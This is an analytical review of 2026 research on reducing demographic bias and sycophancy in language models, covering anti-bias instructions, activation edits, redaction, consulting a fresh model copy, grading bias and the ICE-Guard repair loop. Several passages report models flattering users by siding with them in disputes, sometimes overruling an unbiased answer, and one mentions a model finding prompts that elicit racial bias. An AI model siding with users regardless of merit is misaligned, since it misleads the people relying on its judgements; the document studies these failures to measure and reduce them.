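Unlike an instruction, the edit requires contrasting examples and the ability to change activations as the model runs. Providers of commercial models don't normally allow users to change activations, so Karvonen and Marks could test the edit only on the four open models. They kept the anti-bias instructions in the prompt, so they compared an instruction alone with an instruction plus the edit.

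The edit's advantage is that it does not depend on how a model interprets a sentence. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) offer a possible reason why instructions are fragile. They gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a white name, and it approved both groups equally. Its activations still differed by race, and adding a multiple of that difference in the middle layers reversed nearly all decisions of some kinds. The multiples were large, between 5 and 40, so ordinary applications would not have this effect. But another language model found prompts that made Gemma biased against Black names without an explicit request for bias. If a model only suppresses its use of race, a change of context may bring the bias back.

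The edit doesn't remove all the information either. It fixes an activation's position along one direction, but the model may also represent race or gender in other ways. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested three simple edits meant to switch the gender represented in Llama-2-7B. Newly trained classifiers could still recover the original gender from the edited activations 89% to 99% of the time, compared with 78% before editing. Cruder changes can do harm. In *Fairness Pruning* (2026), switching off neurons that respond strongly to demographic details changed bias erratically and sometimes reversed it.

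An instruction is quicker to try on a newly discovered feature, but the edit may take only a little longer. An automated search that produces counterfactual pairs, like that of Arcuschin and colleagues, already has the contrasting examples needed to calculate a direction. It is uncertain whether the edit would work as well for such features as for race and gender. Models seem to represent those familiar categories similarly across very different texts, while a feature such as formal tone may be harder to separate from what the applicant says.

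## Telling a model to ignore race and gender, compared with removing them

A company can delete race and gender from the text it sends a model instead of telling the model to ignore them. Deletion also provides a standard for judging the instruction, because a model that really ignores some information should answer as it does when that information is absent. Christian and Mazor applied this standard in January 2026 in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, where they call the model's answer without the information its "blinded" answer. Unlike a human recruiter who has already read a name, a model can answer the same question afresh with the name removed.

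### Scenarios that differ only in race and gender

Christian and Mazor began with the scenarios that Tamkin and colleagues had used to test Claude 2.0. A language model had written the versions for different demographics, and they differed in other ways too. Even with the word for race removed, the versions for different races were identical in only 8.5% of cases. A 60-year-old military recruit was "young" in some versions and "elderly" in others, depending on race and gender. Some of the discrimination that Tamkin and colleagues measured may therefore reflect accidental differences in the text.

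To avoid this problem, Christian and Mazor turned 65 of the 70 scenarios into templates. They dropped the other five, including one that asked whether to suspend an account permanently, where "yes" is the bad outcome. Each template has slots for race (Asian, Black, Hispanic or white), gender (male or female) and matching pronouns, which gives 65 × 4 × 2 = 520 prompts. Another 65 blinded prompts leave out race and gender and use "they". They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and GPT-4.1, a much larger commercial one. Both models are now old, and neither had FIT-style training on ignore instructions.

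The measure is the log odds of "yes":

response = log [ p(yes) / p(no) ]

A response of 0 means a 50% chance of "yes", 1 means 73% and 3 means 95%. The difference between a model's responses to a prompt and to its blinded version shows how much race and gender affected that answer. Averaging the absolute differences keeps shifts in opposite directions from cancelling out.

Log odds can reveal a shift that does not change the decision, but they can also make a shift look more important than it is. A distance of 9.24 could take the chance of "yes" from 1% to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9999%, so the averages do not show how many decisions changed.

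### Smaller gaps, larger distances

The table shows the mean distance from the blinded answer with no anti-bias instruction, with three different instructions, and with a redacted copy of the scenario in the same conversation.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No anti-bias instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Do not discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Ignore" race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
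| "If you didn't know" race and gender | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction made the results worse by this measure, but the instructions mostly reduced the average differences between groups. Both models still favoured Black people under all three instructions, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two of them.

The gap between groups can shrink while the distance grows. Suppose a model's blinded response to a loan application is 1.

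| | Woman | Man | Gap | Mean distance from blinded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| "Ignore gender" | 5 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 3.9 |

Telling the model to ignore race and gender removes nine tenths of the gap between the man and the woman. But both applicants now have an over 99% chance of approval, which is far too high given that the blinded application had a 73% chance.

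In the experiment, both models similarly shifted further towards "yes" when told to ignore race and gender. Asking them what they would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender made "yes" much more likely, especially where the answer with those details removed was "no". The activation edit that made Gemma-3 12B more lenient had the same drawback.

The gap can also reverse in individual scenarios without this showing in the average. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 without an instruction, but favoured women by 1.95 when asked to estimate what it would decide if it didn't know race and gender. Qwen went from favouring women by 0.22 to favouring men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate.

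Part of the extra distance may come simply from adding an instruction to the prompt, since any added words can shift an answer. Putting the same instruction into the blinded prompts would separate this effect from the effect of race and gender.

For the last row of the first table, the researchers showed the model the full scenario, added a correctly redacted version as if the model had written it, and told the model to consider only that version. Race and gender no longer had a significant average effect, but the answers were still far from the blinded ones. GPT-4.1's answers were too positive and Qwen's were too negative. The unusual layout of the conversation may partly explain this, but an accurate redaction clearly wasn't enough to reproduce the blinded answers while the original remained in the conversation.

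### Asking a fresh copy

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns its reply. The copy sees only the new prompt, not the earlier conversation. The model has to decide to use the tool and write the redacted prompt itself. The table shows how often the models did this.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% |
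| "Do not discriminate" | 1% | 0% |
| "Ignore" | 30% | 24% |
| "If you didn't know" | 8% | 35% |

The redactions were imperfect. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these prompts, but it left in gendered pronouns 33% of the time under "ignore" and 18% under "if you didn't know". Qwen left them in 78% and 65% of the time, and it stated the race in 7–8% of its prompts and the gender in 10–16%. Sometimes a model sent the scenario without the question, as if the copy had read the conversation.

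The researchers therefore tested separately what the models would do with a good redaction. They put a "yes" or "no" from the copy into the conversation and measured how likely the model was to give the same answer. The overall probability of "yes" is

p(yes) = c · p(yes | copy answers yes) + (1 − c) · p(yes | copy answers no)

where c is the copy's own probability of "yes". Suppose that c is 0.7, and that the model answers "yes" 95% of the time after a "yes" and 10% of the time after a "no". The result is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695, almost exactly the copy's 0.7.

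Both models overwhelmingly deferred to the copy. Under all three instructions, their answers were closer to the blinded ones than with no instruction, and no group had a significant advantage. The method can achieve this when every redaction is correct and the model always consults the copy, but the models fell far short of these conditions on their own.

A company whose application form has separate fields for race and gender can delete those fields and send the rest, so it doesn't need the tool. The tool is more useful for free-form requests, where nobody has prepared a redacted version. It also leaves a record, so anyone can read the prompt that the copy received and see whether the model overruled the copy's answer.

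### Siding with the user

Christian and Mazor used the same approach to study sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user regardless of the merits. They wrote 60 disputes between two people, such as roommates who disagree about washing up. They turned these into 240 prompts, each containing both sides in full, by varying only the order of the sides and which was labeled "my side" and which "their side".

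When a party was the user, Qwen's log odds of supporting it rose by 16.1 and GPT-4.1's by 9.3. In an otherwise even dispute, GPT-4.1 would therefore back a party 99% of the time if that party was the user and 1% of the time if not.

Instructions barely reduced Qwen's shift, which stayed above 11. Most of them reduced GPT-4.1's shift to between 2.5 and 6.6, but telling it not to be sycophantic pushed the shift to −5.9, a strong bias against the user.

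For the blinded version, the researchers replaced "my side" and "their side" with random letters. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not. Qwen accepted it 94% and 89% of the time, though the paper also gives an overall rate of 85%, which cannot be their average because it is lower than both. Sycophancy fell sharply but did not disappear.

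Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly" sycophantic, because they overruled an unbiased answer they could see. That seems too strong, since a model that combined the copy's answer with its own tendency to side with the user would produce the same pattern.

In other experiments, too, changing the input worked better than giving an instruction. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite a user's claim as a neutral question before answering it. On their statistical scale, where higher means more sycophantic, replies scored 1.13 with a control prompt and 0.51 with an instruction not to be sycophantic. The score was 0.16 when the answering model rewrote the claim itself, and −0.55 when a separate model did the rewriting, so that the answering model never saw the original claim.

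However, a more detailed prompt can work better than a plain instruction. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) compared how often models answered "yes" to debate questions when the user hinted at "yes" versus "no". Telling models not to be sycophantic helped some of them but made Llama 4 Scout worse. Adding ten worked examples that consider the opposite hint and the answer without any hint brought the difference close to zero in most models, though it pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 further towards contradicting the user.

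This seems to conflict with the failure of "if you didn't know", partly because the two measures differ. *SWAY* compares the two hinted versions with each other, not with the question without a hint. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore get a perfect score, just as the lenient lender in the invented example has almost no gender gap. The worked examples also let the models reason before answering, whereas the plain instruction required a one-word answer.

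### Information that the task needs

Deleting identity information can remove something the answer depends on. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the decision about what to delete. They added statements of 18 identities, such as "I am a senior citizen", to questions from four benchmarks. Their software finds each mention of identity, uses a language model to check whether the answer depends on it, and removes the mention if it doesn't. They compared this with a system instruction not to use the person's identity. The table shows how much each approach changed the variation in scores between identities, across three models.

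| Benchmark | Instruction | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −11% | −77% |
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | −73% | −89% |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | −10% | −73% |
| StrongReject (harmful requests) | +32% | −57% |

Telling models to ignore race and gender produced a large reduction in variation on only one benchmark, and almost all of that reduction came from gpt-oss-20B. On the same benchmark, variation rose slightly for Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the original differences were below one percentage point, so even a large percentage reduction from either approach was usually a small absolute change. Removing race and gender did not noticeably reduce the quality of Llama's answers.

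People agreed with 98.8% of the rewritten questions in a sample of 500. One correct rewrite removed "I am a high school student" from a question about the covenant for Jewish males, and kept "Jewish males". One incorrect rewrite removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a similar redaction prompt that lists cases where identity should stay in, including medical risk, legal rights, accessibility and questions about discrimination.

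Some features are so tied to a scenario that neither keeping nor removing them gives a fair test. Christian and Mazor left age out of their experiment for this reason. The original data included a 20-year-old retired schoolteacher and military recruits too old to enlist legally. Because age affected whether a scenario was plausible and legal, they could not tell legitimate uses of age from discrimination.

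In résumés, clues to a person's background can run through the whole text. Languages were the main clue to ethnicity in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, but the researchers removed them last, after hobbies and activities, so the test could not show whether the other clues would have been enough on their own. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) gave every applicant the same language, English, and varied only the text about community work and interests. Models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, and right between 8.6% and 69.0% of the time when the clues were subtle.

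Removing those clues would mean deleting whole passages, some of which may describe relevant experience. It may also be unnecessary, because a model can recognise a person's background without using it. Chen and Xiao found no detectable effect on hiring scores, with any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants below 0.13 points out of 100. Rewording doesn't reliably hide gender, which *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports was still easy to infer from German résumés written by language models, even after anonymisation and gender-neutral editing.

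### Grading essays for content

A tester can replace an essay's writing style but can't remove it, so a grader that should judge only the content needs an instruction to ignore the style.

In March 2026, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw tested such instructions in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*. They wrote good answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three altered versions of each answer, one with grammar mistakes, one with informal language and one with non-native phrasing. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded all 240 answers from 1 to 10, with instructions not to penalise grammar, writing style or informal language. The table shows how many points the altered essays lost on average.

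| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six losses were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, most losses were close to zero, and only Qwen's 0.40-point penalty for non-native phrasing in mathematics was significant. The models could check those answers more objectively and gave nearly full marks to most of the mathematics answers.

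Jadhav and colleagues describe this as a failure of prompt-based debiasing. But every prompt contained the instructions, as in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, so the losses measure only the bias that remained. Without the instructions, informal essays might have lost 4 points, in which case the instructions halved Llama's bias, or 1 point, in which case they increased it.

Studies of language models as judges include the missing comparison. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), naming and describing the bias in the prompt raised Gemma 4 26B's accuracy on a test of bias towards authority from 51.0% to 74.8%. But as with the lenient lender, an instruction can reduce bias and still make judgements worse. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) told judges to ignore citations and other presentation features. The strongest wording reduced the rate at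 which a worse answer won because of its citations from as much as 50.5% to zero, but some versions of the instruction also led judges to declare ties between answers that differed in quality.

Slang can make an argument vaguer as well as less formal, so Jadhav and colleagues' essays also don't fully separate style from content. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took more care to separate the two. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 research papers under detailed rules for preserving the content, then had models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 review the versions. Confident wording consistently raised the scores, while the effects of native and non-native style were much smaller and varied between models.

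Even these rewrites may change the content a little. In one example, the confident version describes a method as "preserving" a paper's content and the cautious version describes it as "seeking to preserve" it, which a reviewer could reasonably treat as a weaker claim.

### Disregarding a tool's description

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, March 2026) does compare results with and without an instruction. Szeider gave four models the impossible task of submitting data to a program that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, the models also had to rate its "aversiveness" from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Szeider treats these ratings only as output, not as evidence of feelings.

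The models could also use a tool that supposedly cleared built-up "strain" and restored a neutral state. The tool did not affect the task, so the ratings should not have changed, but they fell by 1.17 points on average after the models used it. In a separate condition, the models were told that such language was cosmetic and that their ratings should reflect only progress on the task. The table shows the average change in rating after the models used each tool.

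| Model | Neutral tool | "Reset" tool | "Reset" tool, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.08 | −0.38 | −0.48 (16 uses) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.00 | −1.48 | Never used the tool |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.30 | −1.52 | −2.41 |
| Grok 4 | −0.57 | −1.38 | −1.12 |

The instruction did not eliminate the effect in Gemini or Grok. Gemini's drop was larger with the instruction, but the instruction probably did not make it larger, because one of the ten runs influenced the estimate unusually strongly and the difference from the uninstructed runs was not significant. With only ten runs per condition, the experiment could also have missed a moderate improvement. GPT-5.1 used the tool too rarely under the instruction for a reliable result.

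In response, Claude stopped using the tool altogether. An instruction meant to change only how a model interprets some words can therefore change what it does. A test based only on ratings after the tool was used would have had no data on Claude.

The neutral tool is the closest condition here to a blinded version because it leaves out the language of relief, though it was presented as a status check instead of a reset. The drops after its use were smaller in all four models. Another condition gave the reset tool a plainer description but kept its reassuring reply. The drop vanished for GPT-5.1 and shrank to 0.90 for Claude and 0.63 for Grok. Gemini's was still 1.61, so for that model, removing the suggestive language from the description was not enough while it remained in the reply.

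## Finding and repairing failures in a loop with ICE-Guard

A repair can fail or cause a new problem, so testers need to rerun their tests after every change. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a loop, ICE-Guard, that detects a bias, diagnoses its source, repairs it and retests the model.

Basu and Chakraborty chose the three types of cue that ICE-Guard tests and wrote the lists of swaps by hand. The loop therefore can't discover a feature nobody suspected, though an automated search for concepts sometimes can. Demographic swaps change details such as a name (James Smith to Jamal Washington). Authority swaps change the prestige of a source (a Harvard Medical School study to a community college study). Framing swaps reword a fact ("95% of patients survived" to "5% of patients died").

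The benchmark has 3,000 short cases covering ten kinds of decision, including sentencing, hiring, lending and investment. Software gives a model both versions of a case and records whether the decision changes. The main test gave each of 11 models ten cases for every combination of cue and kind of decision, or about 300 pairs.

### Flip rates and noise

The main measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the decision changes. Some decisions would flip regardless of what was swapped. To estimate how many, Basu and Chakraborty made 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, such as "substantial" for "significant". Decisions flipped on about 5% of these.

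The table compares the average flip rates for the three cues. The last column follows from the published rates for each domain.

| Cue | All ten domains (%) | Finance (%) | The other nine domains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 5.8 | 22.6 | 3.9 |
| Framing | 5.0 | 20.4 | 3.3 |
| Demographic | 2.2 | 4.7 | 1.9 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that authority and framing matter much more than demographics. But outside finance, all three averages are below the noise baseline.

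The 5% baseline is doubtful. Changing a name should cause at least as many flips as changing a comma, yet the demographic average is less than half the baseline. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had flip rates of only 1.1% to 1.3% across all swaps, so 5% can't be the noise level for them.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) show that noise varies by model and by kind of decision. They ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients without changing anything, and its decisions differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care but 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. A tester therefore needs a separate baseline for each model and each kind of decision. Investment advice may be noisier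 than the other decisions in ICE-Guard, and a single baseline for all ten domains would hide this.

The control edits should also be about as large as the swaps. ICE-Guard's controls change a word or a punctuation mark, but a framing swap can rewrite a whole clause. Yang and colleagues compared gender swaps in medical questions with paraphrases that changed about the same share of the text. When they reanalysed an earlier benchmark of medical decisions with controls like these, only 5 of 120 tests for effects of gender and writing style were significant.

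A flip rate below the baseline does not show that a model is fair, either. Suppose the model says "yes" with probability p to one version and q to the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected flip rate is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½ [2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The term with the ½ is the average noise of the two versions, and (p − q)² is the amount the bias adds. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, the flip rate is 50%, with 49 points from noise and only 1 from the bias. Yet one group gets a "yes" ten percentage points more often than the other. A test of direction, such as McNemar's, could detect this advantage in a large enough sample.

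The problem is less severe in ICE-Guard, because Basu and Chakraborty set the models to answer with little randomness, which pushes most probabilities close to 0 or 1. But they did not test the direction of the flips, so the low flip rates they found for demographic features only weakly support their conclusion that safeguards against demographic bias are "broadly effective".

The ICE-Guard paper also proposes comparing each swap with 20 random word substitutions in the same case. A swap "wins" if it flips the decision more often than the substitutions do on average, and a win rate above 55% is supposed to indicate a systematic effect. But a swap can win only if it flips the decision, so the win rate can never exceed the flip rate, and even finance, with a flip rate of 22.6%, could not reach the threshold.

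### The finance cases

Only three of the 30 combinations of domain and cue had a flip rate clearly above 5%. These were authority in finance (confidence interval 15.7% to 31.5%), framing in finance (13.9% to 28.9%) and authority in hiring (estimate 10.9%, confidence interval 6.4% to 18.1%).

Each combination has only about 110 pairs, from 11 models tested on ten cases each. The two finance results amount to about 24 and 22 flips. If every model was given the same ten cases, a couple of unusual cases could account for much of the effect, and the true uncertainty would be larger than the intervals imply. Basu and Chakraborty also test each model on each combination separately, which makes 330 tests with only ten pairs each. After their multiple-testing correction, a result would need five flips to be significant if no other result were.

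One finance case describes a company with revenue of $285 million, a gross margin of 72%, growth of 28% and a share price 42 times its earnings. In one version, JP Morgan's top-rated analyst rates the shares a strong buy with a target of $450, while in the other, a retail investor's blog gives the same rating and target. A model recommended buying in the first version and holding in the second.

Some of the flips in finance may reflect sensible use of evidence rather than a mistake. The company's accounts are identical, but a price target is a forecast, and a reader might reasonably trust a professional analyst's forecast more than a blogger's. The source matters if the task is to weigh everything in the text, but not if the task is to judge the company by its accounts alone. The survival-rate swap is a cleaner test because both wordings state the same fact.

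Basu and Chakraborty also made 300 pairs from real criminal records in the COMPAS dataset. GPT-5.2 flipped on 10.0% of them, compared with an average of 2.8% for all 11 models on the invented criminal cases. Basu and Chakraborty take this as a sign that the benchmark underestimates bias in real cases. They may be right, but the two rates differ in both the cases and the models tested. For name and race swaps, GPT-5.2's rate was 7.5%, with a confidence interval from 4.6% to 12.0%, so those flips could still be noise.

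### Letting fixed rules decide

In the main repair, the language model only extracts facts from the text into fixed fields, and a short program makes the decision by applying fixed rules to them. In the finance example, the model fills in "strong" for the company's fundamentals and "high" for its price relative to earnings in both versions, so the program returns "buy" both times. No field records who recommended the shares, so the analyst's prestige can affect the decision only if it changes how the model fills in another field.

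Under the published loan rules, an applicant gets 2 points for good credit, 1 for stable employment and 1 for low debt relative to income, and the program approves anyone with at least 2 points. The applicant's name doesn't affect the score. But an applicant with poor credit still gets the loan if they have stable employment and low debt, because those add up to 2 points.

A flip rate can't reveal such mistakes. For example, a program that approved everyone would have a flip rate of zero. Basu and Chakraborty measured how consistent the decisions were, but not whether they were right. To check for these mistakes, a company would also need cases with known correct decisions.

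The table shows the flip rates for the nine models tested both ways.

| Model | Model decides (%) | Fixed rules decide (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.7 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7 | 6.2 |

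Seven models became more consistent, some by a large margin. But fixed rules remove random flips as well as biased ones, so the improvement does not measure the original bias.

GPT-5.2 got worse, and Basu and Chakraborty suggest this is because it extracted facts inconsistently. They could have checked this by having it fill in the fields twice for the same text. The increase in its flip rate is also uncertain, since the first figure comes from only 11 flips in 300 pairs and the second from a larger set of cases.

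The averages hide a worrying increase in education, where the models had hardly ever flipped. Fixed rules raised the rate there from 0.9% to 12.2% for authority and from zero to 16.3% for framing. The models and cases differed somewhat, but that is unlikely to explain such a large increase. In hiring, authority flips fell from 10.9% to zero, and in finance both authority and framing flips fell by about half, to 10.3% and 10.0%.

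A plausible reason is that one of the fields for university applicants, how well they fit the programme, is a matter of judgement. A model that decides directly can weigh a slightly weaker fit against excellent grades. Under fixed rules, a small change in wording may move the field into the next category and change the decision. Basu and Chakraborty recommend fixed rules for decisions with objective criteria, and continued monitoring for more subjective ones.

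### The 78% reduction

Basu and Chakraborty completed the whole loop for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and report a 78% reduction in bias. In numbers of flips, the steps were:

| Stage | Flips in 300 pairs | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides | 18 | 6.0 |
| Fixed rules decide | 5 | 1.7 |
| Fixed rules, with a patched extraction prompt | 4 | 1.3 |

Fixed rules removed 13 of the 14 flips. The researchers then examined the remaining five and found that framing still affected two fields, "fundamentals" and "context". They patched the extraction prompt, and one flip disappeared. This was the only step in which a detected failure led to a new instruction.

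A difference of one flip could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a drop from 1.7% to 1.3% would take about 21,000 pairs in each of two separate samples, one tested before the patch and one after. The retest also seems to have used the same 300 pairs, and a patch written to fix five known failures should do better on those five than on new ones. The benchmark had 2,700 other cases that could have been used for the retest.

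Basu and Chakraborty also give evidence that the original flips were real bias. For all 140 flips from the 11 models, they used a small inference model to compare the reasons given for the two decisions. If each reason entailed the other, they counted the flip as noise. The reasons differed in 80% of cases, which they counted as "reasoned" flips.

However, a model that changes its decision at random will usually write a different reason to match. Two short explanations can also fail to entail each other because they mention different details. A comparison with flips on the control pairs is missing. If the reasons differed in 80% of those flips too, the figure would not be evidence of bias.

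### Turning errors into instructions

Cui, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Errors to Rules*, relied more on written instructions and tested them on held-out data. Their method, ERGO, starts with a one-line prompt for sorting texts into categories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classifies 20 training examples and receives feedback on which answers were right. It then identifies the categories it confused, writes rules to separate them, and rewrites the prompt. After several rounds, ERGO selects the prompt that did best on a validation set, and the researchers score it on a separate test set.

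One task was to recognise hate speech. Some comments were violent or obscene but did not attack a group. The dataset labels "Holy shit! Kill them all!", for example, as not hateful. Under the first new rule, a comment was hate speech only if it both targeted people for their identity and dehumanised or threatened them. In effect, this was an instruction not to treat profanity alone as hate speech. Accuracy rose from 68% to 86.8%, and two more rounds raised it to 88.6%. On the test set, the final prompts averaged 88.1% over five runs.

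Because of the rule, the new prompts also missed some gendered slurs that a broader definition of hate speech caught. A prompt with 20 randomly chosen labelled examples achieved most of the gain without any diagnosis, reaching 85.6%. Instructions based on errors can clearly improve results on new data, but on average they did no better than random examples, which are much simpler to use. Over eight datasets, ERGO raised Sonnet's average accuracy from 80.3% to 85.6%, and random examples also averaged 85.6%.

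Higher accuracy also doesn't mean that a model relies less on spurious features. In a dataset of questions sorted by type, ERGO learned that questions beginning with "What company" or "What team" belong under "human beings". This is a quirk of the dataset's labels, and the rule tells the model to use it. On MNLI, the same process might produce a rule that "never" means contradiction, and that rule would raise accuracy on held-out MNLI data. A loop therefore needs counterfactual pairs like ICE-Guard's as well as labelled test data like ERGO's.

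In *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*, Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026) group a model's errors by cause and write advice for the ten most common groups. They discard any group that comes from a single problem, so that the advice doesn't fit only one case. On separate test sets, the advice raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 75.1% to 81.3% on logic problems and from 47.1% to 49.1% on competition mathematics. On validation problems in logic, accuracy was 79.5% with detailed advice that included right and wrong examples, compared with 76.6% with advice of one or two sentences. ICE-Guard's patch was based on only five flips, which leaves little room to filter out one-off errors in this way.

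### Checking new cases and old repairs

Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Policy*, show why a retest needs new cases. At a logistics company, they refined written rules for reviewing disputes about damaged parcels. In each of eight rounds, they grouped the errors by cause and corrected the rules. The table gives Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy in deciding whether to approve or reject a claim.

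| Prompt | 111 cases used for refinement (%) | 139 new cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| First draft of the rules | 64.9 | 74.1 |
| Refined rules | 79.6 | 77.2 |

On new cases, the refined rules did better than the first draft but worse than no rules, although they looked like a clear success on the old cases. They did help with the harder task of choosing the exact category of each decision, where accuracy on new cases rose from 36.7% without rules to 48.0%.

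Zha and colleagues also turned the rules into a fixed program, and added more rules while the company was using it. On the 993 cases used to tune it, the program was right 79.6% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the refined rules in a prompt. Approving every claim would have scored 74.6%. On the 139 new cases, the program scored 74.1%. It always makes the same decision on the same case, which again shows that consistency and accuracy need separate tests.

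A patch can also undo an earlier repair. In the fifth round, accuracy fell from 90% to 70% because the rules relied on a liability code that a reviewer might already have changed. An automated version of the procedure reverses any patch that lowers accuracy by more than 2%. When a practitioner skipped the procedure and replaced the 62 rules with a four-rule decision tree, accuracy on new cases dropped to 67.5%.

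Even a check on total accuracy can miss damage if a patch fixes as many cases as it breaks. *SEPO* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for improving prompts, therefore lists the examples that each edit fixed and broke, and uses both lists to guide the next edit. On 14 held-out tasks, a small Llama model averaged 61.9% accuracy with its prompts, compared with 58.8% for the best competing method. ICE-Guard's change from five flips to four could mean that the patch fixed one case and broke none, or that it fixed three and broke two, leaving two new failures for the next round to repair.
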